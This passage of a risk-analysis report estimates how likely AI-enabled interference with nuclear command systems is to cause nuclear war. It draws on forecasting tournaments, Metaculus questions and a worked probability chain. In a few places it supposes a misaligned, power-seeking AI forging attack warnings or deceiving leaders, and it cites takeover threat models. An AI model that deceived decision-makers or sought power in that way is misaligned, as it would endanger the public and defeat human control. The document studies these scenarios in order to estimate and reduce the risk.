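The Delphi study divides the social-crisis branch among several categories. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8 per cent, but that category covers AI systems that spread errors inadvertently. The study lists deliberate disinformation and the loss of a shared view of reality as separate risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from different risks are probably correlated, so adding up the categories would not give the chance of a crisis. The experts also did not estimate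 how often any of these harms would lead to war.

### AI and nuclear risk in a forecasting tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on AI and nuclear weapons using the same definitions, which makes it the best source for comparing the two. A catastrophe had to kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Hadshar, who described the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 169 people took part over about five months. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers.

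| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction through AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction through nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to kill nearly everyone. This fits the earlier evidence that a nuclear war would leave many survivors.

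The tournament does not give a figure for the overlap between AI and nuclear war. Some teams listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI could cause extinction, so the AI forecasts probably include some nuclear wars, which the nuclear forecasts may also include. Comparing the separate risks with the total does not reveal the overlap, because the answers are too inconsistent. Superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1 per cent, about twice the sum of their medians for the separate risks.

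The organisers could not reward accuracy about 2100, so they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other participants would say. The superforecasters who did this best gave a lower median for extinction through AI, 0.088 per cent, and the best AI specialists gave 0.24 per cent. Success at this task may not be a good reason to trust the lower numbers, because superforecasters did better mainly by predicting one another. Hadshar suggests that this may only reflect how much time they have spent discussing forecasts together.

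### Whether forecasters expected too little of AI

Events since 2022 are a reason to distrust the lower AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

Forecasters underestimated AI hacking scores by a particularly large margin. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles described earlier, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking skills would bring more scrutiny.

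These errors are a good reason to raise older estimates of how much AI helps attackers. They are much weaker evidence about the later links, such as whether a president would believe a false warning or how many people would survive a war.

In a follow-up survey to the tournament, the organisers told forecasters to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the risk of extinction through AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and AI specialists raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was half of what the specialists had given without it, so most of their disagreement seems to be about what an advanced AI would do rather than when it would arrive. The 1 per cent may still be too low for a fast arrival, because an AGI in 2030 could be more dangerous than one in 2069, as people would have less time to prepare.

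*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, reached a similar conclusion with forecasters chosen for their opposing views. A typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Settling one of the most useful questions that could be answered by 2030 would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of that gap, so rapid AI progress is unlikely to bring the two sides together soon.

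### Where a nuclear war begun by AI would count

Suppose a false warning reaches a nuclear state's command centre, the president orders a launch, and the resulting war kills a third of humanity. The category for this event depends on who or what produced the warning and whose definitions one uses.

The 2023 modellers said explicitly that they would count a full-scale nuclear war under loss of control if a misaligned, power-seeking AGI caused it by spreading false beliefs. They also put unintended escalation by automated military systems there. A war that people started by misusing an AI would go in the other column. This rule prevents double counting, but it splits the nuclear path between the two columns, so the 6.0 per cent is not an upper limit on the path's weight.

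Metaculus has separate questions on AI and nuclear war, and the same war could count towards both. In October 2024 its users put the chance that nuclear war would be the cause of a global catastrophe at 26 per cent, close to the later 25 per cent for AI. But the AI question concerns a "failure-mode", and an AI that forged a warning because hackers told it to has not obviously failed, so a war that began this way might count only as nuclear.

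Another approach is to ask whether people or machines made the decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* uses "misuse" for catastrophes that result from human decisions and "accident" for those such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. This distinction works well for a war fought with obedient AI systems, but less well when a machine deceives a president, because the president still makes the final decision.

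Most entries in this table are inferences from the definitions.

| Source | Hackers use AI to forge the warning | A misaligned AI forges it | A faulty military AI raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 scenario model | Without loss of control | Loss of control | Probably loss of control |
| Metaculus | Nuclear war, perhaps AI too | Both | Both |
| Clarke and colleagues | War | War or a misaligned-AI scenario | War |
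| Hadshar (the tournament) | Nuclear, AI or both | Nuclear, AI or both | Nuclear, AI or both |
| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons and cyberattacks | Misalignment or dangerous capabilities | Probably system safety failures |

The totals for AI and nuclear war depend on how catastrophes that involve both are counted. Suppose there are 40 global catastrophes, of which 20 involve AI, 25 involve nuclear war and 5 involve both. Counting the mixed cases only under AI gives 20 AI catastrophes and 20 nuclear ones, while counting them only under nuclear war gives 15 and 25. If they count under both, the categories add up to 45 instead of 40. Catastrophes in which AI leads to nuclear war are among the mixed cases, and none of these sources reports how many mixed cases there are.

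The choice of category also affects the estimated chance of extinction. In the track-record-weighted Metaculus forecasts of September 2023, an AI catastrophe had about a 55 per cent chance of killing at least 95 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance. Counting a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe and applying the 55 per cent figure would overstate the war's chance of killing that many people more than twentyfold, unless a hostile AI stayed active afterwards.

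### The nearest published figures

Some forecasters have estimated the probability of individual steps relevant to this path. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked a group of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters how likely the United States and China each were to make neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, an essential part of some nuclear command functions by 2028. The forecasters gave 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

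Those figures understate how likely the forecasters thought the technology was to be used, because the question also required public confirmation by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 per cent chance of using it and a 35 per cent chance of that use becoming known, for a combined 21 per cent. The same forecaster thought China more likely to use it, at 70 per cent, but gave a lower combined figure of about 10 per cent because the chance of that use becoming known was only 15 per cent. The group also put the chance of a military clash between the two countries at sea or in the air before 2028 at 19 per cent. None of the questions covered how often such events would lead to a nuclear launch.

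The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) comes closer to linking AI with nuclear war. Its 34 forecasters put the chance at 30 per cent. But deterrence could end without a war, for example if one country could disarm all the others and they gave in. A related question about a third world war within five years of AGI stood at 8 per cent. Neither forecast separates hacking or social disorder from other causes.

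Forecasts about the war in Ukraine offer a little support for the hacking branch. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters judged that nuclear escalation in 2022 was most likely to happen through an accident or a response to a false alarm. A hacker who forged a warning would exploit the same weakness, but the forecast does not estimate how often a false alarm would come from a hacker.

The tournament's forecasts of extinction through nuclear war set an upper limit on the risk of extinction by this path if they cover nuclear wars of every origin. If forecasters counted wars begun by AI under the AI question instead, the limit is the much higher sum of the AI and nuclear forecasts, roughly 0.45 per cent for superforecasters and 3.6 per cent for the specialists. Neither limit covers a permanent collapse with survivors. Deriving a weight for this path from either limit would require an estimate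 of how many nuclear wars that cause extinction begin with hacking or social crisis, which forecasters were not asked for.

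## A worked calculation of the whole chain

Anyone can calculate a probability for the path from hacking to extinction by choosing a number for each step. Nobody has measured these numbers, so the ones below are illustrative and are meant to show how much the answer depends on the values chosen.

| Step, given the ones before | Input | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Acute crisis between nuclear powers | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
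| Serious interference with NC3 | 0.05 | 0.005 a year |
| Leaders misread it as an attack | 0.1 | 0.0005 a year |
| Nuclear use | 0.1 | 0.00005 a year |
| At least one such use in 50 years | – | 0.0025 |
| Large exchange | 0.3 | 0.00075 |
| Human extinction | 0.01 | 0.0000075 |

On these inputs, hacking leads to nuclear use about once in 20,000 years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 50 years is 0.25 per cent, and the chance of extinction is 7.5 in a million. Social crisis affects the result mainly through the first input. If disorder and false information raised the chance of a crisis from 0.1 to 0.12 a year, every probability calculated from it would rise by a fifth.

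Carlsmith's case for giving rough numbers is the better one here, provided that anyone who quotes the 7.5 in a million also says how easily it changes. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put probabilities on a long argument, reasoning that rough numbers make it easier to find out where people disagree than phrases like "significant risk". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI takeover but gave it no probabilities because they thought many of the inputs too uncertain.

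### Changing the inputs

Tripling one input triples the answer. Tripling the first four multiplies it by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

| Change to the first four inputs | Nuclear use, yearly | Nuclear use, 50 years | Extinction, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All divided by three | 0.00006% | 0.003% | 0.09 in a million |
| None | 0.005% | 0.25% | 7.5 in a million |
| One tripled | 0.015% | 0.75% | 22 in a million |
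| All tripled | 0.4% | 18% | 550 in a million |

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) collected forecasts from late 2022 of whether Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 16 per cent in early October, and its rival Good Judgment gave 5 per cent in mid-November. News in between may explain part of the gap, but both groups could follow the war daily. Estimates of sabotage inside secret networks should differ by more than this factor of three.

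Errors in the inputs partly cancel if they are unrelated. If each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the usual rule for combining unrelated errors gives a ninefold error in the product, compared with 81-fold if all four were wrong in the same direction. But someone who is too gloomy about one step is often too gloomy about the rest. For this reason, Murray and colleagues took all the values for each run of their cyber models from the same expert.

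Wide bands can help avoid false precision. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend estimating likelihood to the nearest order of magnitude when there is little historical data. Even that may be too precise for this chain, since the four-input changes in the table cover nearly four orders of magnitude.

The calculation itself could also be wrong, and this possibility matters more when the result is smaller. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a US nuclear test in 1954. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to be very important. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain above omits something equally important, and that the true risk of extinction over 50 years would then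 be 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone contributes 10 in a million to the risk, more than the whole original answer.

### When one cause raises several inputs

Carlsmith warns that people may treat the steps as less connected than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of the Republican nomination, because Trump had to pass six stages with at most a 50 per cent chance at each. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them and prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance. Silver's figures implied 25 per cent at that point. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, and the last two estimates should have allowed for that, although one upset doesn't prove that 2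 per cent was a bad forecast.

Treating linked events as independent can be a serious mistake. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts the trial of Sally Clark, a British mother accused of murdering her two babies. A paediatrician multiplied the 1 in 8,500 chance of a cot death by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But two deaths in one family may share a cause, so the first can make the second more likely. An appeal court overturned Clark's conviction in 2003.

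Bad relations between two countries are an obvious shared cause in the nuclear chain. Suppose relations are very hostile in one year out of ten. In those years each of the first four inputs is five times its average, and in the other years it is a little over half its average. An analyst who thinks about typical years would use the original inputs, which are the averages in the middle column below. The right-hand column gives the correct inputs.

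| Step | Average over all years | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interference | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Misreading | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Nuclear use | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Product | 0.00005 | 0.003 |

The true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, about 63 times the figure calculated from the averages. Hostile years account for half of all crises, 90 per cent of crises with interference, and 99 per cent of crises with interference that leaders misread. By the last step, the analyst should therefore consider hostile years almost exclusively.

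American warning procedures once created a similar link. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and needed only two of the three for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, the intelligence could already point to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could complete the warning. Because NORAD feared sabotage, it also treated an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. A hacker might therefore have needed only to switch off a sensor, without faking any missiles. These accounts are decades old and the procedures may have changed, but they suggest that 0.1 could be much too low a probability for misreading during a crisis.

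A hacker who wanted a war might also wait for a crisis before attacking. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledged that this assumption may be wrong.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) suggests modelling shared causes by adding a "common parent", a single factor that affects several steps, such as an attacker's skill. In the nuclear chain, one parent could be hostility between the two countries. Another could be the ability of the best available AI, which might help attackers break in and also make officials more likely to suspect a break-in. The method has gaps even for the AI risks it was designed to model. Murray and colleagues did not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, though they accept that more people would attack if success became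 more likely.

### Vivid stories and long lists

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should stop multiplying the probabilities of stages. Carlsmith notes that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things must happen first. He also notes that some outcomes do require many things to happen, and nuclear war through hacking is one of them.

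People tend to judge a detailed story more likely than the probabilities of its parts allow. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although the first group's question covered every break, including one that followed an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to picture.

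A story about AI agents blinding a warning system in the middle of a standoff has the same appeal. One way to test it is to work backwards from an overall estimate. A 5 per cent chance that the story ends in nuclear use within 50 years implies about 0.1 per cent a year. With one crisis a decade, interference, misreading and launch would all have to happen in 1 crisis in 100. If the three steps are equally likely, each needs a chance of more than one in five. Someone who finds those chances too high should lower the 5 per cent estimate.

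Adding up routes can exaggerate a risk too. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates accumulate over a long list. If ten separate routes to war each have a true chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, and an author gives each 1 in 1,000 because anything lower feels like dismissing it, the total is 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent.

How finely to divide a chain is partly a matter of judgement. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues favours splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but warns that experts may then imagine different mechanisms for each piece, so the combined answer describes no coherent event. It also advises against adding steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one. An author using the chain above could make that mistake by lowering the chance of misreading because presidents would doubt their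 screens, then lowering the chance of launch because of the same doubt.

### One chain against a general multiplier

AI could also make every route to nuclear war a little more likely without any single major break-in, by shortening the time for decisions or worsening relations. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, that deterrence between the United States and Russia has around a 1 per cent chance a year of failing, from all causes. If AI raised a 1 per cent risk by a fifth, it would add 0.2 percentage points a year, 40 times as much as the entire hacking chain adds.

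The comparison still holds with a lower starting estimate. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 put the probability of a war with more than 10 million deaths at the equivalent of about 0.24 per cent a year. A fifth of that is still almost ten times the probability calculated for the chain.

The weakness of the multiplier is that "a fifth" can't be checked step by step, as the hacking chain can. AI could also lower the overall risk. If it helped staff to explain false alarms and so cut the overall 1 per cent by one two-hundredth, the reduction would cancel the risk from the hacking chain. So whether AI raises or lowers the overall risk matters more than the exact size of the chain's result, unless the chain's inputs are several times too low. If all four were tripled, the chain would give 0.4 per cent a year, more than the multiplier adds.

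A modeller who wants to add the two results has to take hacking out of the 1 per cent first.

### How much of the risk belongs to AI

Some of the risk from the hacking chain would exist without AI. Suppose the chance of serious interference would then be 0.02 instead of 0.05, and the chance of misreading 0.08 instead of 0.1. The yearly risk would be 0.000016, so AI adds 0.000034, about two-thirds of the total.

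Suppose instead that nobody could interfere with NC3 without AI. AI is then a necessary cause of every war this chain produces, but so are the crisis, the misreading and the order to launch. If there were 100 such wars, removing any one of these four causes would prevent them all. Crediting each cause with every war its removal would prevent therefore adds up to 400 wars, although there were only 100.

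Shapley values, a method from game theory, give shares that add up to 100 per cent. The method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and assigns each the average difference it makes. When all four causes are necessary, the war happens only once the last is in place. Each comes last in a quarter of the orders, so AI's share is 25 per cent. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore report different shares for AI, one 100 per cent and the other 25 per cent. The 100 per cent figure is the one to use when deciding what to fix, because a government that secured its networks would prevent all of these wars.

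Murray and colleagues used a version based on logarithms, partly so that necessary factors would not lose credit to one another. It divides up only the increase in risk that AI causes. In the two-thirds example, interference rose by a factor of 2.5 and misreading by a factor of 1.25, so they account for about 80 and 20 per cent of the increase, respectively. The crisis and the launch account for none of it, because AI did not change them.

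### Which input to measure

In a simple product, a given percentage change has the same effect whichever input it applies to, so the best input to measure is one that is very uncertain and whose range research could narrow. The ranges here are again illustrative, and each row changes only one input.

| Input | Plausible range | Yearly chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.0025% to 0.01% |
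| Interference | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.001% to 0.03% |
| Misreading | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.0005% to 0.025% |
| Nuclear use | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.0005% to 0.015% |

Historians can already narrow the first input by counting incidents, starting with the 60 that Baum and colleagues compiled. Authorised test attacks can show whether interference is possible, but not whether an enemy would choose it. No exercise can reproduce a real decision to use nuclear weapons. Barrett and colleagues found that this decision was among the uncertainties that most affected their model, along with the time available and the number of serious alarms.

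Misreading is the strongest candidate. Governments could show warning crews and senior officials unexplained faults on realistic displays, some caused by testers and some by broken equipment, in both calm and crisis scenarios. In the war games run so far, players were told that their command system was vulnerable, so those games did not test misreading. Results from the proposed tests would also apply to false alarms that no hacker caused, so they would help estimate the general multiplier.

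A modest number of exercises could change the result substantially. Touzet and colleagues describe Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with limited data. If the initial estimate of 0.1 carries as much weight as ten exercises, and officials then misread none of 50 new exercises, the estimate falls to 1 in 60. If they misread ten, it rises to 11 in 60. The yearly chance of nuclear use would be 0.0008 per cent in the first case and 0.009 per cent in the second.

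The chance that a large nuclear exchange ends in extinction is even less certain than any of these. But it applies however the war begins, so a better estimate would not show whether hacking deserves more attention than other routes to nuclear war.
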